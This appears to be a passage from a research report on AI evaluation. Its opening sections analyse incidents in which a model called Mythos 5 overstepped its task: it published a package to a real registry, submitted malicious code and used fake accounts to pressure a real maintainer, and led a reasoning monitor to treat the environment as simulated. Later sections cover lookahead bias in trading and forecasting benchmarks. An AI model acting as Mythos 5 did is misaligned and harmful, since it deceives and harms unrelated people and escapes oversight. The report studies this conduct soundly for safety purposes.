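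When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. An investigator with only the log would not see this and might give the model considerable credit for stopping. The model would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions if it had an independent 5.5% chance in every ten, but it might never have stopped if its choices were strongly linked. Anthropic could not tell which was more likely.

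### Replays with a real, unrelated person

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a separate incident in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The code was never accepted, and AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

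Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI did not know at first "when the agent understood it was taking real world action". The institute's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes replays that researchers used to study this question. The replays start just before the model submitted the code, when its context included a summary of its earlier work. That summary misleadingly used the words "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. The researchers replaced these words with neutral wording in every replay, then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

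Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, and in 3 of 25 when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK". Because the samples are small, the underlying rate could be as low as 89% in the first case and anywhere from about 3% to 31% in the second. "Continued" includes preparing an attack, so these rates don't measure completed harm.

The researchers also asked the model directly about the attack instead of letting it resume the task. After about four clarifications, it answered more than half the time that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also frequently continued when they answered that a real person would be harmed, while Claude Opus 5.5 never continued.

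Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarizes Anthropic's findings as serious overreach and dishonesty. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities to Pressure a GitHub Maintainer* (2026), Anthropic called the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty".

### Why the replays seem to disagree

A single clear line stopped Mythos 5's original plan in Anthropic's replays, but 16 clarifications did not stop it in AISI's replays. One likely reason is where the information appeared in the model's context. Anthropic tested this by reminding the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the action. AISI's clarifications were part of a long summary,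 after which the model could work for up to 50 more turns.

The replays also started at different points. In Anthropic's, Mythos 5 was still choosing a plan, while in AISI's it was about to carry one out. Every replay starts with earlier actions already taken, so a high rate of continuing does not show that the model would have chosen the same plan from the beginning.

AISI ran Mythos 5 through 100 new simulated scenarios, each with a history of failed attempts at the task. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model tried to deliver malicious code to an unrelated party in 60% of runs, so the July incident was probably not a fluke.

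### What a model's statements can show

Investigators rely heavily on a model's written reasoning, but it may leave out what drove an action. In AISI's tests, depending on the model, only 11–57% of the replays in which the model continued the attack included any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems. The reasoning can also be misleading. Anthropic found that a program that monitors models' reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led the program to conclude that the environment was simulated.

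Asking the model afterwards has different problems. Asking about harm draws the model's attention to something it may not have been considering when it acted, so its answer is not a record of what it believed then. The wording of the question also affects the answers. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether the maintainer was real, rather than whether a real person would be harmed, the mismatch between answers and conduct was clear in only three models. In Anthropic's study, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note that operators would not read.

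The answer also depends on when investigators ask. Anthropic paused the PyPI run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By action 250, the figure was about 15%, although the evidence for a real connection had grown. It was near zero when the model published the package, jumped to about 40% after the surrounding software summarized the context for a second time, and then settled at around 30%. An investigator who asked only when the model published the package could have wrongly concluded that it had never suspected anything.

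Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. They consider 15 kinds of reason invalid, all of which favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project, although many real programmers use such assistants. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a simulation, which reflects models' confusion about the current date. The researchers knew the maintainer was real when they drew up the list, so hindsight could have made some of the reasons look worse than they were. For example, a planted project might well be more likely than an ordinary one to include an instructions file. The file was still very weak evidence, though, because the model had found the project by searching a site with a vast number of real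 ones.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tools produced a signal that the environment was real. These tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as only weakly suggestive.

Replays have their own weakness because they are simulations. A model that detects this and attacks may be reasoning correctly, and one that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave unusually well. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the incident because it recognized the simulation so often. Later Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5 in the 100 scenarios, but they also suspected more often that they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not say how much their conduct had improved.

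### Should a misled agent be excused?

An agent usually has to trust its operator's description of the task. The operators in Anthropic's four incidents told the models that they had no internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope. If the environment had been a simulation, the operators would have wanted the models to attack the available targets. AISI's task was also misconfigured and had no apparent solution, and Cyber Daily reports that this pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people because it assumed their training made this unnecessary.

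An operator's statement is evidence, but other evidence can outweigh it. Mythos 5 wrote at action 82 that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be wrong, so it knew how much depended on whether the internet was real. It had more than 1,300 further actions to investigate before publishing, but Anthropic found that it never systematically tested this. By the inquiry standard, failing to test was a fault regardless of what the test would have shown. The operator's statement is an even weaker excuse in AISI's replays, where the summary stated that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person.

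Some models could stop more easily than others. The internal research model's original test gave it no way to end the task without penalty. When Anthropic added one in replays, the model used it every time, within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The command failed because of another configuration error, and the model tried seven more times. The operators were at fault for leaving it no way out, but that did not force it to break into someone else's machine. Only 1% of its written thoughts mentioned that the machine might belong to an unrelated party.

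## Do agents look less competent when hindsight is removed?

Economists faced this question with central bankers long before anyone asked it about AI. Governments revise their figures for national output for years after first publishing them, and researchers who judged old interest-rate decisions usually used the latest revision. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, went back to the figures that officials at the US Federal Reserve had in front of them between 1987 and 1992. He tested Taylor's rule, a formula that the economist John Taylor had proposed as a description of the Fed's behavior:

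interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap.

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain, and it is negative in a slump. The rule matched the Fed's decisions closely when it was calculated with revised figures. The figures available at the time produced noticeably different rates, which matched those decisions much less well. A rule based on the Fed's own forecasts matched them better.

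In later papers Orphanides applied the same method to the high-inflation 1970s. Economists working from revised data had concluded that the Fed responded too weakly to inflation. Orphanides argued that officials had responded sensibly to estimates that greatly overstated how much the economy could produce. If officials believe that output is 6% below capacity when it is really at capacity, Taylor's rule gives them a rate 3 percentage points too low, even if they follow it exactly. Economists still dispute his account. Boivin (2006), in *Has U.S. Monetary Policy Changed?*, also used real-time data and found that the Fed did respond weakly to expected inflation in the second half of the decade. Real-time data also cannot show whether officials should have doubted their estimates of capacity.

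In this example, the people judging the officials had hindsight, and removing it made the officials look better. In most AI backtests, the agent has the hindsight, so removing it tends to make the agent look worse. Removing hindsight can change the agent's score, its rank among other agents, or how it compares with people, and one can change without the others. For example, if every agent loses ten points, the ranking stays the same.

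### Trading returns after the cutoff

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the returns of five published trading agents from April to September 2021 with their returns from July to December 2024. All five traded Nasdaq-100 shares and ran on GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, so the model could have learned what happened in the first period but not the second. The market rose by almost the same amount in both periods (13.8% and 13.4%), but the agents' returns were 50–72% lower in 2024, so a 40% return in 2021 would have fallen to between 11% and 20%. Their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, fell by 51–62%.

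Li and colleagues attribute the agents' returns in 2021 to the models' memory of past markets. They asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about share prices and market events from January 2022 to June 2023, and the models averaged at least 85% on every type of question. When they altered the agents' inputs, for instance by replacing real prices with random ones, 69–82% of the predictions stayed the same. Both results fit their explanation, but neither measures how much memory contributed to the 2021 returns. A prediction can also reasonably stay the same when one of its inputs changes.

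Two periods with the same overall rise can still reward different strategies. Benhenda (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Look-Ahead-Bench* and included simple trading rules. These rules have no memory, so their results show how much the change of period alone could affect returns. Each trader divided its money among five large technology stocks. The table gives each trader's return minus the return from buying and holding all five, in percentage points.

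| Trader | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Rule: buy recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Rule: buy recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Rule: follow moving averages | −27.8 | −17.8 | +9.9 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

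The three ordinary models' performance declined more than that of any rule. But buying recent losers and trading at random each became about 10 points worse, even though neither rule had any hindsight to lose. If the change in the market hurt the models as much as it hurt the worst-affected rule, leakage would account for only 4 to 11 points of their decline.

Pitinf-Large is a commercial model made for backtesting, with a stated cutoff of January 2020, so its training data should not include the results of either period. Its steady performance and that of two smaller models in the same family support the leakage explanation. DeepSeek's result fits that explanation less well. Benhenda gives its cutoff as July 2024, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* gives December 2024 or January 2025. If the later dates are right, DeepSeek's training data may include information about much of the second period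 too, yet its returns fell the most. The comparison also covers only five stocks and six monthly decisions per period.

### How much of a forecast depends on memory

In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) measure a model's memory instead of comparing periods. They had Llama-3.3-70B read 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies, published between 2012 and 2023, and judge whether each was good, bad or neutral for the company's shares. In a separate prompt, they gave the model only the company's name and the date of the day after the headline, and asked it to say whether the share price had gone up or down, or that it did not know. They used the probability the model put on "up" or "down" as the measure of memory. It averaged 0.88 for 2020, when the pandemic made share prices front-page news, and zero for 2024, after the model's cutoff.

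The model's judgments predicted the next day's returns even where this measure was zero, but the relationship was about twice as strong where the measure was one. Across all the headlines, about a third of the apparent predictive power would disappear if the model recalled nothing. In a second test, the model read transcripts of company earnings calls and predicted investment spending two quarters later. It claimed to know hardly any of those outcomes, and only about 2% of the apparent predictive power would disappear without recall.

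Some of the remaining signal could be memory, because models have often memorized figures even when they answer that they don't know them. The contrast between the two tasks is still useful. A company's quarterly investment spending attracts much less discussion than a jump in its share price, so a model has less to memorize. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey, also concludes that the size of the bias depends on the task, and cites a study that found it modest for predicting next-day returns from news.

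### The same events with and without names

An evaluator can hold market conditions fixed by running an agent twice on the same events, once with the company's name and dates and once without. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, did this for 598 earnings announcements by 56 large US companies in 2020, 2022 and 2026. Two trading days before the market's reaction, the agents had to decide whether to buy the shares, bet against them or do nothing.

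The largest gain came from an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash. On announcements from before the model's cutoff, its average market-adjusted return per announcement was 0.33% with names and 0.01% without them. After the cutoff, it lost 0.26% with names, which was 0.22 points worse than without them. A falling market can't explain this reversal, because both versions traded the same events. Useful knowledge about the companies can't easily explain it either, because the agent would still have had most of that knowledge soon after the cutoff. But for three other models, names never changed returns by more than 0.07 points in either period.

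Wang also gave GPT-5.6 Luna a company's ticker symbol and the dates but no news or prices, so it had only its memory to rely on. It correctly predicted the direction of the shares for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after it. Over the full sample it was right 57.9% of the time, while no agent that read the evidence did better than 54.5%.

Names had a different effect when the agents chose which shares to buy after bad news had pushed the price down. Seeing the names improved their choices in six of eight comparisons, and for the agents that reasoned in several steps, the advantage did not shrink after the cutoff. Those agents may have been using legitimate knowledge of the kind of company whose shares had fallen, in which case hiding names would deprive them of useful context. Hiding names can also help, however. Benhenda describes a 2023 study by Glasserman and Lin in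 which a model judged news better when it could not see which company the news was about, apparently because its general opinion of the company interfered with its judgment.

### Agents with no skill to lose

A larger test of ordinary trading found little apparent skill that hindsight could have inflated. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models 91 times through the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022 and the rising market of 2026. Beta measures how far a portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the return that remains after subtracting the part due to such exposures. No run had a significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. The agents' trades did about as well as the same trades made in a random company from the same sector.

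A single run could only have detected an alpha of about 14% a year or more, so a non-significant result in any one run is only weak evidence against skill. The average across runs is stronger evidence, and it indicates that the agents had almost no skill.

Showing the agents real names and dates raised their returns by 1.3 percentage points on average, mostly because they held more stock rather than because they chose better stocks. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall how individual shares had moved in 2022 quite well (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.25 after its cutoff), but its forecasts were no more accurate when it could see the names. The earlier experiment on company revenues also showed that a model can have an outcome in its weights without using it.

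### Timing, costs and the list of stocks

Trading backtests also mislead for reasons unrelated to the model's memory. Wang tested a rule that buys a share for one day after good news about earnings and bets against it after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule made 0.32% per trade. When he delayed each trade until the next market opening after the headline, it lost 0.07%. Many companies publish results in the evening, so the first version often traded at a closing price from before the news was out. This is also temporal leakage, but it would inflate the results even of a model that knew nothing about the period.

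Trading costs can turn a real forecasting signal into a loss. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings of how positive the news was were weakly but measurably related to the next day's returns. Acting on them would have meant replacing 82% of the top-rated shares every day, and a cost of 0.027% on each purchase and sale would have wiped out the gain. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found transaction costs stated for only 47 of 80 trading systems. Ignoring costs overstates returns both before and after a cutoff, so it does not explain why they fall at the cutoff.

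Hindsight can also enter through the choice of stocks. Wang's 56 companies are all large today. Buying equal amounts of each would have made 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The gap arises because a list of today's large companies leaves out those that shrank or failed. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that 26.8% acknowledged the risk of using later information, while only 1.2% mentioned this bias toward survivors.

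### When the order of systems changes

All three ordinary models beat Pitinf-Large by at least 7 points in Benhenda's first period, but Pitinf-Large beat all of them in the second. Anyone choosing a model from the 2021 results would have picked DeepSeek, which then did worse than holding the shares. *Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (2026) cites a similar finding from LiveTradeBench, a test in live markets, where models that did best on fixed benchmarks did worse at trading.

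Some of these rankings were unreliable with or without leakage. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. An evaluator who ran each model once could easily get a different order the next time.

Removing later code moved some coding agents several places in the ranking, but removing later information from medical records barely changed the ranking of diagnostic agents.

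A score can also stay about the same when an evaluator blocks later documents. Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra their investment research assignments twice, once with the frozen archive and once with the open web. It scored 68.1 with the archive and 68.3 with the web, although 57% of its web runs included sources from after the as-of date. In one case, the search returned the sales figures the model was supposed to forecast. Much of the score depends on sound analysis, which later facts do little to improve, and the archive may also have supplied better documents that offset the loss of leaked information. The similar scores therefore don't show that the leaks had no effect on the forecasting questions.

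DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored highest on the criteria that depended on how events turned out, with 40.3. GPT-6 Astra scored 37.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 37.6, though both had beaten it overall. Leads this small on a few dozen assignments could be luck, and the result is no reason to prefer DeepSeek's research.

### The early claims of human-level forecasting

In 2024 several groups reported that language models could forecast about as well as people. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes two of the best-known results. Halawi and colleagues found that a system with access to news search approached the accuracy of a human crowd. Schoenegger and colleagues combined the forecasts of twelve models and could not distinguish their accuracy from that of a crowd of 925 people. That September the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, described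 its own forecasting system as superhuman after it got 87.7% of a set of resolved Metaculus questions right, compared with 87.0% for the crowd.

The results from Halawi and colleagues and the Center for AI Safety came from backtests with web or news search, so the leaks described earlier could have affected them. The analysis *AI forecasting in 2026* does not treat such papers as proof that any system had matched the best human forecasters, and notes that many acknowledge leakage.

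Schoenegger and colleagues had used questions whose answers were still unknown, which prevented leakage, but their test had only 31 questions. If the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, its average over 31 questions has a standard error of 0.2/√31 ≈ 0.036. A test of that size could not reliably detect a real gap of 0.025.

The same gap separated the general public from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts, in early results from ForecastBench. According to Epoch AI, this benchmark asks only about events whose outcomes are not yet known, and a program generates some of its questions from databases. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores of 0.096 for superforecasters and 0.121 for the general public. The best language model scored 0.122 when it could see the crowd forecast and 0.136 when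 it could not. The models were close to the general public, as the more modest claims of 2024 had suggested, but well short of superforecasters.

### What live tournaments found

Metaculus has repeatedly matched a team of the best AI forecasting bots against a team of professional forecasters on questions that were still open. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score in each season. A negative score means the professionals did better.

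| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals were clearly ahead in the quarter when the Center for AI Safety made its claim, and they stayed ahead until at least the middle of 2025. The bots then nearly closed the gap within a year. Leakage can't explain this improvement, because the answers did not exist when the bots made their forecasts.

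Prophet Arena, another live test, produced mixed results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events that had resolved by October 2025, about three quarters of them in sports. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market's own prices, a difference well within the margin of error. The models could see those prices before they answered, so a model could come close to the market's score by copying them. Betting a dollar on each question according to GPT-5's forecasts would have returned about 94 cents per dollar. The models did better than the market long before an event but fell behind in the last hours, when traders reacted faster to news.

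### How good the best systems are now

On ordinary live questions, the best AI systems of late 2026 forecast about as well as the best human forecasters. In Wilson's latest results, from December 1, the gap between the two teams was so small that one at least as large would arise by chance about 94% of the time if they were equally good. This does not prove that they are equal, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The result also applies only to the best bots, since a team of all 274 entrants scored −12.08.

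Other live results are similar. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in late August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and bots. He works with a company that enters such agents, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. These leading systems mostly add research steps and other software to a general model. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

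In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity, objecting that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with people who made their forecasts in 2024. The criticism is fair for ForecastBench, which needs a statistical adjustment to compare forecasts on different sets of questions. It does not apply to Metaculus, where the professionals answered the same questions as the AI systems in the same season.

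Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) adds that superforecasters were still well ahead on prediction-market questions that spring, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI. The company describes this as about 50% more error for the AI. Since March, ForecastBench has used a scale that Murphy defines as 100 × (1 − √Brier score) before an adjustment for difficulty. On that scale, the superforecasters score roughly 80 and the best AI roughly 76.

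Neither people nor machines have clearly beaten the market on these questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared each of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August with the market price it had received along with the question. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median and an AI system called Cassi came closest.

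*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Alexander believes the claim, and a profit from live bets can't come from knowing the answer in advance. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to mention it, so a few successes are weak evidence of how such systems usually perform.

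The live results also cover only questions that are answered soon. Among the skills still to be tested, Alexander lists conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic victory at the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody can check that forecast.
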